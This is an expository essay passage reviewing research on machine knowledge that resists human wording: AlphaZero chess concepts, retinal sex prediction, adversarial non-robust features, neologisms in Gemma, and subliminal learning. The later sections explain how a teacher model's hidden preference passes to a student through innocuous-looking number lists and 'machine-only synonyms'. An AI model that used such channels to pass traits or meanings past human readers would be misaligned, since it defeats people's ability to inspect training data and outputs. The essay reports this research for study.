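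The Python programs in Lehmann's study are similar, because their writers could revise them after seeing where they failed. The programs succeeded on 97 to 100 percent of attempts at new levels. Lehmann also trained the fixed network on the levels the writers had been shown, and it succeeded on at most 11 percent. The comparison was unequal, because the writers read the rules of the game while the network had to learn them from a few levels. The network's design had enough capacity to play the new levels, since it could fit them when Lehmann included them in its training.

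GEPA, by Agrawal and colleagues, allows a closer comparison with weight training. It improves the instructions in a language model's prompt by having a model read records of failed attempts, write down what went wrong and propose better instructions. Agrawal and colleagues compared it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the model's weights according to its scores, and reported that GEPA did better on average and needed up to 35 times fewer attempts. One likely reason is that a written account of a mistake contains more information than a score.

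This is good evidence that some of what training adds to a language model fits into a page of instructions. But those instructions work only because of what the model's weights already contain. To follow a rule such as "flag messages that sound urgent and ask for money", the model must already be able to recognise urgency. A prompt of 10,000 characters carries only about 10,000 bits, so it could not replace training that had to add millions of unfamiliar facts.

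Some content can be stored either as text in a prompt or as changes to a model's weights. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) describes language models that edited smaller ones. Each editor received sixteen worked examples of a task and changed the smaller model's weights so that it could do the task without examples in its prompt. The study tested this on six tasks and reports that such edits can match fine-tuning. Here too, the model being edited already understood language.

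## Whether knowledge without ready words can be taught or passed on

Writing a network from a description requires a description, but in several cases a network could do something that nobody knew how to explain. Researchers tried to find out what the network had learned, or to pass it on without an explanation. These cases are a better test of whether some knowledge has no human wording than invented examples, such as the unknown factor behind the early deaths, because researchers can measure whether a person or another network has acquired the ability.

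### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between the network's internal representations and concepts that chess players already use and have names for.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that players lack. They assumed that each concept is a direction in AlphaZero's activations. Before a move, AlphaZero explores possible continuations and prefers the one with the best prospects. The researchers compared the activations along this continuation with those along a worse one, and searched for a direction v that satisfies

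v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ is the activation along the preferred continuation and z⁻ is the activation at the same step of the worse one. Suppose a layer has two units, with activations of (3, 1) and then (4, 2) along the preferred continuation, and (1, 2) and then (2, 3) along the worse one. The direction (1, 0) qualifies because its dot product with the activations is higher along the preferred continuation at both steps, at 3 against 1 and then 4 against 2. The direction (0, 1) fails at the first step, with 1 against 2. The researchers favoured directions that use few units, and reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.

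This search produces many directions that are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in three ways:

1. They searched only in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. The concepts would then be ones that AlphaZero had learned late in training.
2. They collected example positions for each concept and used some of them to train an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move. They kept the concept only if this student could learn it and apply it to the remaining examples. This removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.
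3. They tried to rebuild each remaining direction from typical activations in human games, and again from typical activations in AlphaZero's games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error, which removed a further 27.1 percent.

The last filter measures novelty by what grandmasters played. A concept that players understood but seldom had a chance to use could therefore pass as new.

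Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or explanations for the concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
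|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because there were only four players and the puzzles varied in difficulty. Scores may also have risen simply because the grandmasters learned to expect strange moves. The researchers had ruled out a similar explanation for the AI students by training some of them on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less, but there was no such comparison for the grandmasters.

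Very little of this was put into words. The method outputs puzzles, and the researchers wrote their own descriptions of only a few concepts, warning that these descriptions may not capture the concepts fully. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then retreated it to that square. With the pawn advanced, White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position, but White would be lost if the pawn had not moved.

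That explanation fits in a few sentences, but it is harder to say what this puzzle has in common with another on the same concept, in which White regroups the queen and prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues concede that the common element is unclear. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, so he may have picked up something that nobody had stated. But the researchers taught with examples to avoid the problems of written explanations, and did not test whether a written lesson would have worked as well.

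### A patient's sex in a photograph of the retina

In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported that a network could predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina with an AUC of 0.97. Ophthalmologists do no better than chance at this, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. Unlike AlphaZero's concepts, the property this network predicts has an ordinary name, but we lack words for whatever in the photograph reveals it.

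*Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the result. Two groups published similar networks the following year. The network in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) was right for 86.5 percent of photographs from the collection it was trained on and 78.6 percent of photographs from elsewhere, according to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.80 for photographs from a varied group of patients and 0.90 for three-dimensional scans. Networks can therefore predict sex from images of the retina, but some of the cues they use may be specific to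 one collection of photographs.

Attempts to find the cues have had limited success. Korot and colleagues' network relied on the area around the fovea, where vision is sharpest, while Munk and colleagues' results pointed to the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. A doctor who knows which region a network relies on still does not know what to look for there.

Other researchers started from properties that people can measure. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* uses an index that combines measurements from the photographs into one number. Anyone could write down the formula for such an index, and it might correctly describe how men's and women's eyes differ, but it would not show that the networks use the same differences. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* says that the features behind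 the networks' predictions remain elusive, even with heat maps that highlight the parts of an image a network relied on.

One possible reason is that the network adds up hundreds of slight differences, each of which might be easy to state but too weak for a doctor to notice. That would support the view that trained weights are too irregular to summarise, but not the view that the cues are beyond human language.

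### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an image that a network classifies wrongly because someone has altered it too slightly for people to notice. Suppose a unit adds up the brightness of 10,000 pixels, each measured from 0 to 1 and multiplied by a weight of 1 or −1. Raising every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering every other pixel by 0.01 raises the total by 100, though no single pixel changes enough for a person to notice.

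At first, researchers tended to see such errors as faults in the networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, claimed instead that ordinary photographs contain patterns that predict the right answer very well but are easily disturbed by small changes. They called these patterns non-robust features and described them as incomprehensible to humans.

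In their main experiment, the researchers slightly altered each photograph in a training set until a network classified it as something else, then gave it that label. A picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network classified ordinary photographs well, so it must have learned from the alterations. When the researchers instead removed the non-robust features from the training images, the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate.

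Later work has qualified this conclusion. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. A description of a bug would be about those weights and would teach nothing about photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the claim that the patterns are properties of the images themselves.

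People can probably make some sense of non-robust features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of these features respond to small patterns that occur together with ones people recognise, and may be easier to interpret than they look. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give an adversarial image. Their guesses were well above chance for most of the images.

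A text can still fully describe a pattern that no one can see by listing changes to pixels. A reader could calculate with this list, as with the list of a clarinet's frequencies, without being able to recognise the pattern.

### New words that a model can explain

The proposal that people should coin words for machine concepts leaves open how to find out what such a word means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked the model what a new word meant. They used the training method from that proposal on Gemma 3 4B, starting the new word with the numbers of a neutral word such as "accurate". The method adjusts only the new word's numbers, so the model behaved as before whenever the word was absent.

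Each training example was a question followed by a request for an answer of the new kind, with the new word as the adjective. It came with an answer that had the desired quality, such as flattery, and an ordinary one. The researchers used 2,100 examples per word and tested the word on 100 other questions. They measured how much of the gap between ordinary answers and training examples it closed:

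score = (result with the word − ordinary result) / (training result − ordinary result)

For instance, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the examples for the word meaning "one sentence long" averaged 1.2. A score of 98 percent means answers with the word averaged about two sentences.

The researchers then asked Gemma twelve questions about each word, such as what answers of this kind are like. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, turned the replies into a written instruction. To test the instruction, the researchers used it in place of the new word and measured whether Gemma's answers changed in the same way. They also tried single words that Gemma had given as synonyms.

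| Quality of the answers | New word | Written explanation | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Full of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Average of all seven qualities | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The written explanations preserved most of the effect, though Gemma had never trained on a description of any of these words. In this round-trip test the model itself reads the explanations, so a person might not understand one that scores well. The explanation of the word for wrong answers calls for a tone that is either enthusiastic and confused or brief and unhelpful, and often for a random word. A person could follow it and produce useless answers without realising that the word stood for incorrect ones.

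One synonym worked on two language models but would mislead almost any person. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that it had been trained to treat as meaning "one sentence long". When asked for "a lack answer", Gemma shortened its answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash had not been trained on the original word, but its median answer still fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Both models come from Google, so they may have picked up the association from similar training.

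All seven qualities already had English names. The researchers also trained a word for a less familiar quality, that of being an answer to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma succeeded in 67 percent of attempts when its prompt contained the word and in 28 percent when it contained five examples instead. The comparison favours the word, because it was trained on many more than five examples. This quality can be defined in a sentence, but someone who knows the definition still cannot tell by reading two answers which one has it.

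### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

Machine-only synonyms are at least words that people can see and test. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model picks up a preference from text that has nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set up the experiment like this:

1. They instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
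2. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student", another copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never receives the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names cats more than it did before, sometimes with remarks such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

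A person who read all 10,000 lists would find only numbers and no mention of cats. But many numbers would have been acceptable at each point, and the teacher's preference slightly affects which ones it produces. Suppose an ordinary model writes 412 once in every 1,000 numbers and the teacher writes it twice. One occurrence of 412 is almost no evidence of the preference, but in 100,000 numbers the teacher will write 412 about 200 times instead of about 100. The information is in the choice among equally suitable texts, so it is not part of any text's meaning. A reader would have to know how often the ordinary model writes 412 to notice the difference, and how a love of cats changes those frequencies to interpret it.

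A copy of the teacher has both kinds of knowledge built into its weights. For example, a model might calculate its score for 412 as a + b and its score for "cat" as a, with a and b both equal to 1. Telling the teacher to love cats has the same effect as raising a to 2, so its score for 412 rises from 2 to 3. The student starts with a = b = 1 and trains only to match the teacher's score for 412. Training raises both weights equally, to 1.5, so the student's score for "cat" also rises, from 1 to 1.5. If a model instead calculated its score for 412 as c + d and its score for "cat" as e, the same training would change c and d but not e.

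Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind for models with the same starting weights, and found no transfer between models with different starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that shared starting weights help greatly but are not necessary. They compared students with controls trained on numbers from a model without the preference, and counted the students that were more likely to name the animal than any control was.

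| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among these students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

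Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after such long training that the students became worse at ordinary text.

Part of the hidden signal is easy to state. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the lists with a random one, drawn with the same frequencies as the first numbers in the teacher's lists. These lists kept between 40 and 92 percent of the effect in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. For Pythia, a table of frequencies therefore contains much of the signal, but a person could read the table without learning that it has anything to do with an animal. Earlier researchers found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in larger models, so the order must matter more there.

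*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a study which found that the signal depends mostly on a few places in the lists, where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Another study found that the instruction given to the teacher acts much like a fixed direction added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar direction.

The effect is unreliable even between copies of one model. Nief and colleagues trained students through adapters of different widths. The share of answers naming wolves was 8.9 percent without training, 50.4 percent with an adapter 32 numbers wide, and only 10.3 percent with one 512 wide. It also fell to 12.9 percent when they removed the standard opening instruction that had been present in training. They found no effect without an adapter and concluded that adapters cause it. That conclusion is too strong,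 because Tang and colleagues found the effect without an adapter in a small Pythia model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the effect but reports that it is stronger for some traits than others and nearly absent in one model.

The student can also learn a vaguer trait than the one the teacher was given. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) shows that the student's preferences for similar animals, cities or colours also rise, often more than its preference for the one the teacher preferred.

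Someone with access to the weights can sometimes put the hidden preference back into words. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies it without the lists of numbers, by comparing the student's adapter with directions for ordinary words calculated from the original model. A hospital that fine-tunes a network on another model's output could therefore learn more by examining how the weights changed than by reading the output.

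### What was enough to pass each ability on

| What the model had learned | What people can state | What has passed it on |
|---|---|---|
| To give short or flattering answers | Nearly all of it | A written instruction |
| To prefer cats | All of it | A written instruction, or lists of numbers between similar models |
| AlphaZero's new chess concepts | Reasons for particular moves | Example positions with solutions |
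| To tell sex from a retina | Where networks look, and some measurable differences | Labelled photographs, to other networks |
| To use non-robust patterns | The pixel values, and sometimes a related visible pattern | Altered photographs, to other networks |

The preference for cats is weak evidence for knowledge that human language can't express, because the researchers gave it to the teacher model in a sentence. Only learning it from the lists of numbers requires a similar network. AlphaZero's concepts are stronger evidence, since people have so far learned them only from examples, but a good chess writer might still manage to say in a sentence what the puzzles have in common.

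Non-robust patterns come closest to what the fourth view describes. A new network learned to classify animals from Ilyas and colleagues' altered photographs, while a person who studied the same photographs and labels would have learned to call dogs cats. The new network did not have to be a copy of the first. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* notes that adversarial examples often fool networks with other architectures and training sets, which suggests that many networks learn the same patterns. To learn these patterns, people may need a new word less than they need a different way of seeing the photographs, such as a display that exaggerates the slight changes.
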